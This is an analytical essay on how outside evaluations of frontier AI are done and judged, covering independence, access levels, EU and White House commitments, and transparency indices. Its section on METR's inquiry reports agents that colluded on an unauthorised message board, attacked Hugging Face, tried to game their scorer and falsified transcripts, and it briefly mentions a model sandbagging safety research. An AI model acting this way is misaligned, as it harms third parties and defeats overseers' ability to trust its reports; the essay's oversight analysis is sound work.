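Even a genuine third party could be doing any of several jobs. Suppose again that a developer has promised not to release Model X if three or more of ten biology undergraduates can use it to grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. An outsider could:

- evaluate the model, by recruiting other students and running a trial of its own design;
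- review the developer's tests, by reading the laboratory records and asking whether they support the conclusion, perhaps without ever using Model X;
- send in an expert, such as a virologist who spends a week trying to get dangerous advice out of the model;
- audit the organisation, by checking who can overrule a failed trial, how well the company guards the weights, and whether staff were already using Model X internally before anyone tested it.

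The same company can easily get different results from these assessments. An auditor might find excellent procedures at a developer whose model is dangerous, and a virologist might find nothing alarming in a model that any employee could copy onto a laptop. A developer that paid for only one of the four could probably still use the term "third-party evaluated".

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives the industry's account of what outside assessment is for. It covers tests of models and safeguards but not broader audits, and describes three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

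Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, for example by repeating its tests. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors usually repeat only the tests whose results raise concerns, such as those close to a threshold. This is sensible because a model can pass narrowly by chance. Suppose that two of the ten students in the undergraduate trial succeed, so Model X passes by one student. If the true success rate among such students were 30%, Model X would still have a 38% chance of passing. If an outside laboratory repeated the trial with ten new students, the chance of passing both times would be only 15%.

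But a repeated trial has the same flaws as the original. A reviewer of the method would ask whether growing the harmless virus takes the same skills as growing the dangerous one. A reviewer of the whole argument would ask whether a trial with ten students can support a claim like "Model X cannot meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon". It probably can't, even if both trials went perfectly.

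Robustness means testing the same safety claim with methods the assessor chooses. This can reveal dangers the developer never thought to look for, whereas confirmation mostly shows whether the developer looked properly.

Supplementation means giving the developer outside expertise or extra staff. The Frontier Model Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity in busy periods. If a developer brings in four virologists for a month, their help may make the model much safer, but nobody has checked the developer's conclusions. Calling the model "third-party evaluated" would therefore be inaccurate, though the developer could say "Outside specialists helped us test Model X."

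### Five questions about independence

Readers can look for signs of an evaluator's independence by asking who chose it, who paid for the evaluation, who set the scope, what access and time it had, and who could block publication.

The choice of evaluator matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would each catch a certain fault 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that at least one misses it is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A developer that could consult all five and publish only the most flattering report would therefore usually have one that doesn't mention the fault. It could do nearly as well by learning over the years which evaluator tends to find the fewest faults.

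Developers and evaluators have proposed different tests for payment and other ties between them. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* in September 2026 as an open letter with more than 100 signatories. It says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators should refuse any payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

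Accenture, which Anthropic names as one of its evaluators alongside METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, seems to pass one of the two tests and fail the other. It is a consultancy with annual revenue of around $70 billion, so it hardly depends on Anthropic for money. But since December 2025 it has also been Anthropic's partner in selling Claude to large companies, which looks like significant other business. Keeping the evaluators apart from the sales staff wouldn't change this, because the letter's condition applies to the whole organisation.

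The stricter test is better at excluding real conflicts of interest, because a firm that could easily survive losing a partnership may still want to keep it. But the Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and excluding every firm with an AI business would rule out most large consultancies and accountants. The letter's signatories also have an interest, since some of them presumably hope to be the embedded evaluators. Neither test stops a developer from paying its evaluator an ordinary fee.

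An evaluation's scope is easy to overlook because an evaluator can answer a narrow question perfectly. If the developer asks only whether Model X helps novices grow viruses, a favourable report is not evidence about computer hacking. Readers who see "third-party evaluated" will not know that the evaluation excluded hacking unless the developer or evaluator publishes the scope.

A developer's right to block publication is sometimes reasonable, for example when an evaluator has obtained a working recipe for a pathogen. Anthropic adds that some information is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power it uses. Its solution is to show evaluators the sensitive material and have them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This works only if the evaluators decide the conclusions, so the AI Evaluator Forum asks for "full editorial control". The Forum also wants evaluators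 to disclose their access and the terms of their work, which would publicly answer most of the five questions.

### How much evaluators can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) surveyed published evaluation reports, standards and research to find out what access outsiders get or could get. The time available ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A few days is enough for an evaluator to run tests it has already built, while 20 working days also lets it design new tests for the specific model, find the broken ones, and run them again.

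The paper distinguishes time from access to the model and from information about it, and then combines access and information into three levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and models with low systemic risk |
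| AL2 | Also see some of its inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Examine all its inner workings and train it further | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

An evaluator can use the probabilities to calculate how often a model will give a particular dangerous answer. If the answer is four words long and Model X gives the words probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, each given the words before it, the model will produce that answer on average once in a thousand tries (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.001). An evaluator at AL2 can calculate this from a single request, while one at AL1 would need about a thousand requests to expect to see the answer once. This helps with rare failures, because a clean result from a few hundred requests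 reveals little about them. Rare harms are still hard to measure, however, because a dangerous answer can be worded in many ways and the evaluator has to think of them.

Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with AL1 access, who can only send requests, may still get a helpful-only version of the model with the filters switched off, so AL1 access is not necessarily weak. Readers would learn more from "AL1" than from "third-party evaluated", but they would still want to know which version the evaluator used, and the levels also leave out time.

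Developers have some good reasons for limiting access. An evaluator who learns how to defeat the filters could leak the method, and one who works for several companies might accidentally carry secrets between them. Arranging safe access also takes time from staff who are busy preparing a release. Charnock and colleagues think measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements, could deal with most of these problems. That seems plausible for documents but less certain for the model's weights, since even a single theft could not be undone.

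### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories promise to test these models for systemic risks, to have qualified independent evaluators test them too, and to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time.

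The Code allows two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already met the Code's conditions. It also does not need them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

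The exception for similar models makes sense for small updates, since repeating a month of biology trials after a change to the model's tone would waste scarce experts' time. Its weakness is that the developer decides whether the models are similar. The exception for failed searches could apply often while so few organisations do evaluations. It might also reward a developer for offering terms so poor that no evaluator accepts them, although a regulator could ask to see the terms.

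The Code is less definite about access. It calls for "appropriate" access, which could mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, and they expect the standards to change. This risks circularity, because if "best practice" means what good companies do now, and those companies start giving evaluators three days instead of ten, the standard will fall even though the Code's wording stays the same.

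### What six developers have promised and disclosed

| Developer | Signed the EU Code in 2025 | Signed the White House Accord in 2026 | Can anyone download the current model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google (Gemini 4) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon (Ergo) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral (Large 4) | Yes | No | Yes |
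| Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic has been unusually specific about its evaluators. In October 2026 it announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of the company's Risk Reports over the previous year. Anthropic was also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Employee-like access could reveal much more than a week of testing, because an employee can ask colleagues about their concerns and read documents that nobody thought to send to an outsider. However, Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and grants their access. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the approach will produce meaningful oversight.

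OpenAI has named METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, as outside assessors of one incident. The incident mainly involved an internal prototype, so their work is not an evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind's agreement with CAISI also names a tester, but an agreement to test future models doesn't show what CAISI found in any particular model or how long it had to test it.

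Anyone can download Amazon's, Mistral's and Moonshot's models. A university can examine the inner workings of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, train it further and publish the results, and Moonshot has no say in the scope, schedule or conclusions. In those respects, the university is more independent than any evaluator that Anthropic or OpenAI invites in. But it doesn't get the developer's internal test results or details of the training data, and it can start only after release. If it finds a serious problem, Moonshot can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Comparisons of these companies should therefore consider evaluation before release separately from evaluation after it.

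### METR's inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents that were each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to investigate. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

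According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to understand the program that scored their work. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for a general way to cheat and thought that Hugging Face might have useful information. They also researched how to falsify their own transcripts, which the investigators used as evidence. The agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

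METR describes the terms of the work in enough detail to answer the five questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who chose the investigators? | OpenAI invited them |
| Who paid? | METR took no fee, but accepted about $400,000 of free credits for using OpenAI's models |
| Who set the scope? | OpenAI set the dates, June 26 to July 13; the inquiry left out earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and its planned fixes |
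| What access and time did they have? | Six days on site over three visits, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Who could block publication? | OpenAI could remove anything that wasn't public, apart from the general scope and terms |

Press coverage focused on funding. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had supplied the credits for an inquiry into its own agents, and that the investigators had used them on a model from the same family as the attackers.

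The credits seem less troubling than a fee of the same size because METR used them to run the analysis and couldn't spend them on salaries or rent. If METR had paid for the usage itself, it would have given $400,000 to the company it was investigating, which would also have raised doubts about its independence. It could have used another company's model, but OpenAI would almost certainly not have agreed to send its agents' private reasoning to a competitor. Still, relying on OpenAI for the means to do the work is a kind of operational dependence, even when no one profits from it.

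The choice of model raises a separate problem. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in the time they had, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". If models in one family tend to overlook or excuse the same behaviour, the analysts might have missed what the attackers did for the same reason the attackers did it. There is no evidence that this happened. An investigator could check by having people, or a different company's model, read a random sample of the transcripts.

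The strongest reason for doubt is METR's own admission, in a footnote, that its need for good relationships with AI companies affected its judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though it stands by its substantive claims. Its work depends on those relationships, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. No rule about payment would remove this pressure, because a company could still refuse to invite the investigators next time. A legal duty to let them in would help much more.

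There is also good evidence that the inquiry was genuine. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but it invited the team back to answer questions about the data, and again to provide more transcripts after the team wrote in its second private report that the set was incomplete. The extra time allowed the investigators to correct at least one mistake. They had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. The published report is also not flattering to OpenAI.

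The redactions are harder to judge from outside. The private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to trust METR on this, but they don't have to rely solely on the company that made the redactions.

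On balance, "third-party" is a fair description if the scope is stated with it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls the work a "third-party assessment of the model behavior observed during the incident", which is about as much as the evidence supports. The same passage separately describes firms such as CrowdStrike as advisers that validated findings and helped identify improvements. It would be wrong to say that outsiders had assessed OpenAI's security, its response to the attack or any model it sells. METR did not check the company's own report on the incident or see it before publication.

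### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the four layers of oversight it asks companies to have: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside assessor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms similarly. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

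Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a critical gap because it doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The firm would probably gain business if the signatories had to use accredited assessors.

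The accord's wording supports the criticism. The promise, as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who will carry out "independent assessments". The board committee must also be "independent". None of these clauses defines "independent" or sets qualifications for the assessor, and the whole document is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, who does not sell audits, makes a similar criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), saying the accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

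Desai's commercial interest is more of a reason to question the remedy than the complaint. Anyone can check whether a definition is missing, but its absence doesn't show that accreditation is the best way to supply one. Desai does concede that model experts and auditing experts each lack some of the other's skills, and that neither kind of expertise is enough to assess everything. The signatories may also still supply a definition, since they agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

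Even if the accord defined independence perfectly, it would have another weakness. The outside assessor has to establish whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. A developer could design a filter to stop 60% of requests for help with biological weapons. If an independent auditor found that it stopped 60%, the auditor would have to report that it was operating as intended. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the accord calls for confirmation but not robustness. The clause is still useful because companies' controls sometimes fail. For example, Anthropic's hacking tests were supposed to have no internet access, but the models found that they did. An outsider checking that control might have found the mistake first.

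Under the accord, the assessor's findings also go to the board committee, and neither the quoted clause on outside assessment nor Mascellino's summary mentions publication. One signatory could let a METR team work inside the company for months and publish its findings. Another could hire consultants for two weeks to confirm that its filters are switched on, send their report to the board, and release nothing. Both would keep the promise, and both could tell customers that an independent third party had assessed their safety controls.

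## Whether the terms are already being diluted

A single survey can show that developers use a term unevenly, but dilution is a change over time, so showing it requires comparison with an earlier survey. Suppose thirteen developers call their models red-teamed and only four explain what the testing involved. That would suggest dilution if nine had explained their testing a year earlier, but not if only two had.

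### What would count as proof

To show that a term had lost meaning, a researcher would need to know what developers did to justify using it at some earlier date, then show that the same developers later used it while doing less, as measured by the same criteria.

Each condition guards against a mistake. Without a measurement from an earlier date, a term that was always vague can look as if it has been diluted. If the criteria get stricter, a developer can publish the same information twice and score worse the second time. If the group of developers changes, the average score can fall even if no developer's score has. The large studies published so far all fail at least one of these conditions, though some come close on particular points.

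### Have definitions widened?

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote about safety in documents collected by July 2025. The researchers searched each company's website for seven words, including "safety", "trust" and "harm", and took the top 25 results per company. Of the 75 documents, 38 were updates (such as posts about a policy change or a new committee), 28 were opinion pieces, and 9 were help or research pages. The researchers coded passages by subject and rhetorical technique, looking especially at whom the companies presented as having authority.

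All three companies described safety as work that never ends. OpenAI wrote that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so it would release systems gradually and improve them as it learned. The companies spread responsibility across themselves, their users, governments and civil society, but left it unclear who would answer for actual harm. They also drew comparisons with older industries. Anthropic likened its evaluations to the monitoring of nuclear power stations and the flight tests of new aircraft.

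In the aircraft comparison, an aircraft has to pass its flight tests before it can carry passengers. OpenAI is right that no laboratory can foresee everything people will do with a chatbot, but a company could likewise set a pass mark for release and keep testing afterwards. If the company describes safety only as a continuing process, readers can't tell whether it has fallen short.

This kind of analysis depends heavily on the reader. De and colleagues take safety to include inclusion and equitable access, so a company that uses the word more narrowly may look evasive by their standard. They also covered only three companies and relied on a search engine to select the documents. The main limit here is that they had no earlier set of documents for comparison. The documents they collected span some time, since one describes GPT-4 as OpenAI's latest model and another reports on 2024, but the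 study pools them. Its results are therefore evidence that companies use safety language loosely, but they can't show whether companies use it more loosely than before. De and colleagues call for studies over time.

Promises to pause are better evidence of change, because companies wrote them down and dated them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of experts grade AI companies about twice a year for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In the July edition, the reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a red line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the same conclusion, but it relied on the index, so it isn't independent evidence.

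Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further and said companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates Anthropic's policy. The company weakened its general promise to stop, but the policy still requires delay in two scenarios.

Anthropic has almost certainly widened its definition of "responsible scaling" (anyone can compare the two texts), and the other three have probably weakened their pause pledges too. The evidence for the other labels is much weaker. The meaning of "red-teamed" widened a great deal when AI developers borrowed the term from computer security, but it has had no narrow definition within AI that could be widened further. Nobody seems to have established a dated baseline for "aligned" or "third-party evaluated", so a confident answer either way would be a guess.

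### Do companies report less than they used to?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is one of the few measures of AI companies' disclosures that covers several years. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model, on subjects from training data to risk tests, and award a point for each adequate disclosure. Scores rose between *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) and *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), then fell most of the way back to the 2023 level in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

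| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Companies that supplied their own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | None |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 14 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 |

Some of the drop from 58 to 41 may reflect changes to the questions rather than companies disclosing less. The researchers kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. They also made some of them stricter. A company used to get a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same paragraph in both years could therefore have lost a point.

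The 2025 edition also covered Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four scored below average. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the apparent fall.

Comparing each company's score with its own earlier score avoids the problem of newcomers. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The smaller losses may not mean much, because a company could easily lose 5 points if its staff were too busy to discuss its provisional score with the researchers. In 2025, the final scores after these discussions were almost 10 points higher on average than the provisional ones.

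Meta and Mistral probably did become less open about their main models. Their losses are harder to attribute to the stricter questions, because Amazon faced the same ones. Mistral supplied its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered its score somewhat. But Anthropic also stopped supplying one and lost only 5 points, and Meta supplied one in both years.

Even so, the index covers openness of every kind, and only five of its 100 questions in 2025 dealt directly with a model's risks. In one of the clearest backward steps, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. That comparison meets every condition for proof because it involves the same company and the same information at two dates, but it doesn't concern red teaming or alignment.

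On safety testing itself, the 2025 edition is mostly a snapshot, and it shows very uneven reporting:

- 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do.
- 9 listed the risks they had considered.
- 5 named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.
- 4 tested for risks before release and published the results at release.
- 3 reported how well their safeguards worked.
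- 1, IBM, published enough for outsiders to repeat its risk tests.

A company that published its risk tests a month after release would have failed the question about testing, so these numbers show how many companies reported on time, and more may have run the tests. Wan, Klyman and colleagues point out that companies also have a reason to publish tests of ability but not of risk. Evidence of ability helps sell a model, while a published list of risks could help someone sue the company.

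The five developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, earned an average of 40% of the index's points for reporting on risks, compared with about 28% for the eight developers of closed models. But IBM and AI21 Labs earned most of the open-weight developers' points. Meta and DeepSeek each got one out of five, and Alibaba got none. Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models came out worst in a December comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. The two results are compatible because a developer can carefully document a model that behaves badly.

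There is less evidence about model cards in general. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. It also notes that there is no standardised data for tracking progress on fairness, privacy and explainability. Researchers therefore can't yet tell whether developers report these results more or less often than before.

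A study by Wang and colleagues (2025) comes closer to a comparison over time. As Wan, Klyman and colleagues describe it, the study looked for public evidence that 16 companies were keeping promises they made to the White House in 2023. It found the least evidence for the promise to protect model weights from theft, on which 11 of the 16 had published nothing by the end of 2024. In the 2025 transparency index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures against theft.

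The share of companies disclosing something about weight security therefore rose from 31% to 62% within a year, although the two studies covered different companies and asked different questions. Part of the increase came from some companies publishing new information after the index's researchers asked for it. The same thing happened in 2024, when companies published new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 questions. So a company that discloses nothing often has an answer but hasn't seen a reason to publish it.

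We can be confident that many developers don't report the basis of their safety claims. We are much less sure whether the problem is growing. Half as many companies supplied reports to the index in 2025 as in 2024, and a few have clearly become less open, so a general decline in transparency is somewhat more likely than not. For transparency about safety testing in particular, the evidence doesn't favour either answer.

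### Are developers doing less of the work?

Developers seldom publish how many testers or hours of testing a label represents, so nobody can total them across the industry. The grades in the Future of Life Institute's index are a rough substitute. One of its six areas, risk assessment, covers tests for dangerous abilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, outside testing before release, and rewards for finding faults. Reviewers are supposed to grade what companies did for their current main models, not what they promised. In July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in this area, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

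The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives overall scores from a year earlier, on a scale where a C is 2 and a D is 1.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
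| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Six of the seven companies with scores at both dates improved over the full year, and xAI got worse. Four companies dropped a grade or more over the last six months, and only Meta rose. The six-month comparison has more consistent criteria, because the institute carried over 35 of the 37 indicators. The two new ones, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, may have lowered some grades.

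Most of these changes are small enough to come from the grading. Seven reviewers apply their own weights to the indicators, and the institute averages the results. Replacing one reviewer with someone who graded every company a full letter lower would reduce each score by about 0.14. A new reviewer joined the panel for the 2026 edition. DeepSeek's move from F to D and back to F within a year might reflect real changes at the company, but it could equally reflect more lenient grading that winter. The large gaps between companies are much more reliable than the small changes in each company's score.

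The index also partly measures cooperation and agreement with the institute. Its indicators include answering the institute's survey and endorsing a 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. xAI didn't return the survey in 2026, for the first time since the index began. The institute also warns that it can't check companies' claims and often can't tell poor practice from poor disclosure.

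Some evidence suggests that the leading developers are doing more. In the first edition of the index, in late 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to grades reproduced in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since risen to a C. In 2026 the reviewers praised OpenAI's outside testing and the breadth of its risk assessment. They noted that Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company.

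Outside testing has also become harder to avoid. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its abilities before the public launch in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. Both events are evidence of more pressure to test, and probably of more testing, but neither shows how thorough the testers were.

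The most persuasive evidence on this side is that developers publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic retracted its innocent explanation of how Claude broke into real companies' systems, and OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly done worse work on safety research. A company has no marketing reason to invent such results, so they are more credible than a favourable score. They also show that the tests behind them can produce unfavourable results. However, outsiders see only the bad results that a company chose to release or couldn't hide, and both of these companies were already among the most open.

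The three or four leading developers are probably doing more safety testing than they did in 2023, though this judgement rests on scattered evidence and no one has measured the change. There isn't enough information to judge the rest. The leaders may also need to test more just to keep up with their models' capabilities. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws for as little as $50 a run, so a security test from 2024 might be almost irrelevant to it.

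### Better leaders and a lower average

The best practice could rise as the average falls if the leaders are improving while developers that report little adopt the same terms. At first sight, the Future of Life Institute's scores fit this pattern. The average for the seven companies it scored in both summers rose from 1.40 to 1.47. Adding Alibaba and Mistral lowers the 2026 average to 1.27, so the overall average fell even though most companies improved.

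But the rise among the seven is only 0.07, about half the change that one strict reviewer could cause. Alibaba and Mistral were also already developing AI before the index added them. Mistral had been releasing models for years and signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. When the institute began grading it, the average fell, but the amount of safety work being done stayed the same.

The transparency index shows a similar split. Its highest score rose from 54 to 95, while the average rose and then fell. But IBM scored the 95, and the developers of the most powerful models were in the middle. Of the six companies covered in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest overall scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025. The leading developers differ a lot on risk reporting, where OpenAI and Anthropic each earned three of the five available points and Meta and Google each earned one.

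Wan, Klyman and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one, which is roughly consistent with the economic argument about safety labels. So are the exceptions. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored 68 on average, more than twice the average of companies that serve both businesses and consumers. Business customers can use details about training data and risk tests, and they may be liable if something goes wrong. Some sellers evidently do supply this information when buyers understand it and ask for it.

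Neither index records whether a company uses the labels, and this matters more than any of the problems with scoring. A developer that fails every indicator but never calls its model red-teamed isn't diluting the term. To show that the labels are spreading to developers that do little of the work they describe, someone would have to go through each company's documents year by year and record which labels it used and what work it did to support them.

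At least one developer has clearly not delivered what it promised in a safety commitment. Z.ai signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (as Zhipu), but according to the Future of Life Institute, which collected its evidence up to June 2026, it still had no published safety framework more than a year after the deadline. Having signed the commitments is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's safety practices than it seemed at the time. One case doesn't establish a trend, but the signature is useful to check because signatories promised to publish a safety framework by a set date.

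The harm done by a label's spread would depend on what else the reader knows. In a hypothetical market, ten developers call their models red-teamed, and seven of them describe their tests. Two years later, an eighth has started describing its tests, and six other developers have adopted the word without describing anything. The share of developers using the label who describe their tests has fallen from 70% to 50%, although no developer has got worse. A buyer who knows which company made the model loses nothing, because she can look up that company's record. But a hospital whose supplier says only that its note-taker runs on "a red-teamed model" now has a lower chance that a description of the tests exists.

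## Standard definitions and reporting rules

Someone with authority could help a buyer like that hospital by defining "red-teamed", by setting a minimum amount of work developers must do before using the word, or by leaving it undefined and requiring developers to publish the facts behind the claim.

### Defining the word

ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards organisations, write international AI standards through a joint committee. Their AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. Their series on testing AI is still incomplete. An overview published in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025) adapts older software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on a system's risks.

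ISO/IEC plans a separate part on red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, with definitions, methods for planning and running an exercise, and procedures for reporting the findings. The committee registered the project in April 2025. In late August 2026 the German standards institute, DIN, still listed it as planned, so there is probably no international standard definition of AI red teaming yet. Another unfinished ISO/IEC part, on the quality of systems that generate text, builds on 42119-7. Since 42119-7 will offer guidance, developers could presumably ignore it and keep using the term "red teaming".

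The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed a "zero draft" on testing and evaluation as raw material for a formal standard. NIST does not expect to prescribe particular methods, because they are changing too fast. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a group of ten governments' AI institutes, published best practices for automated tests by third parties, but did not cover red teaming.

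If ISO and IEC eventually define red teaming as testing in which people or programs respond to a system's defences as an adversary would, the definition would usefully exclude an overnight run of 520 fixed prompts. Like the existing definitions, it would still cover the work of both the eight specialists and the three freelancers. To distinguish between them, it would also have to specify hours, access and expertise, and so set a minimum standard for red teaming.

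The recent history of "open source" shows how developers may respond to a definition they dislike. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that has maintained the usual definition of open-source software since 1998, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. A system qualifies only if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

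Some free-software advocates objected that the definition let developers keep the training data itself private, which they thought made it impossible to study or rebuild the system properly. Defenders answered that a hospital can't lawfully publish patient records, so a stricter rule would exclude many medical models. Meta, by contrast, found the definition too strict. The licence for its Llama models prohibited some uses and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, so Llama didn't qualify. Meta replied that there was no single definition of open-source AI and kept calling Llama open source.

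Other developers have been more careful. OpenAI described its gpt-oss models as "open-weight" in August 2025, although "oss" usually stands for open-source software. The definition may have encouraged this, but people were already using the term "open-weight" before it existed. A legal definition probably influences developers more. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, and under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines a model loses the exemption if its licence restricts who may use it based on how many users they have.

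"Open source" is easy to check, because anyone can read a licence and see whether the code is there. Yet the Open Source AI Definition didn't change how Meta uses the term. A public definition of "red-teamed" will probably have even less effect on its own, because outsiders can't see what testing took place. The Open Source AI Definition did help critics, who can now point to the clause in Llama's licence that conflicts with it. Before, each side could only insist on its own sense of the term.

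### Setting a minimum for the work

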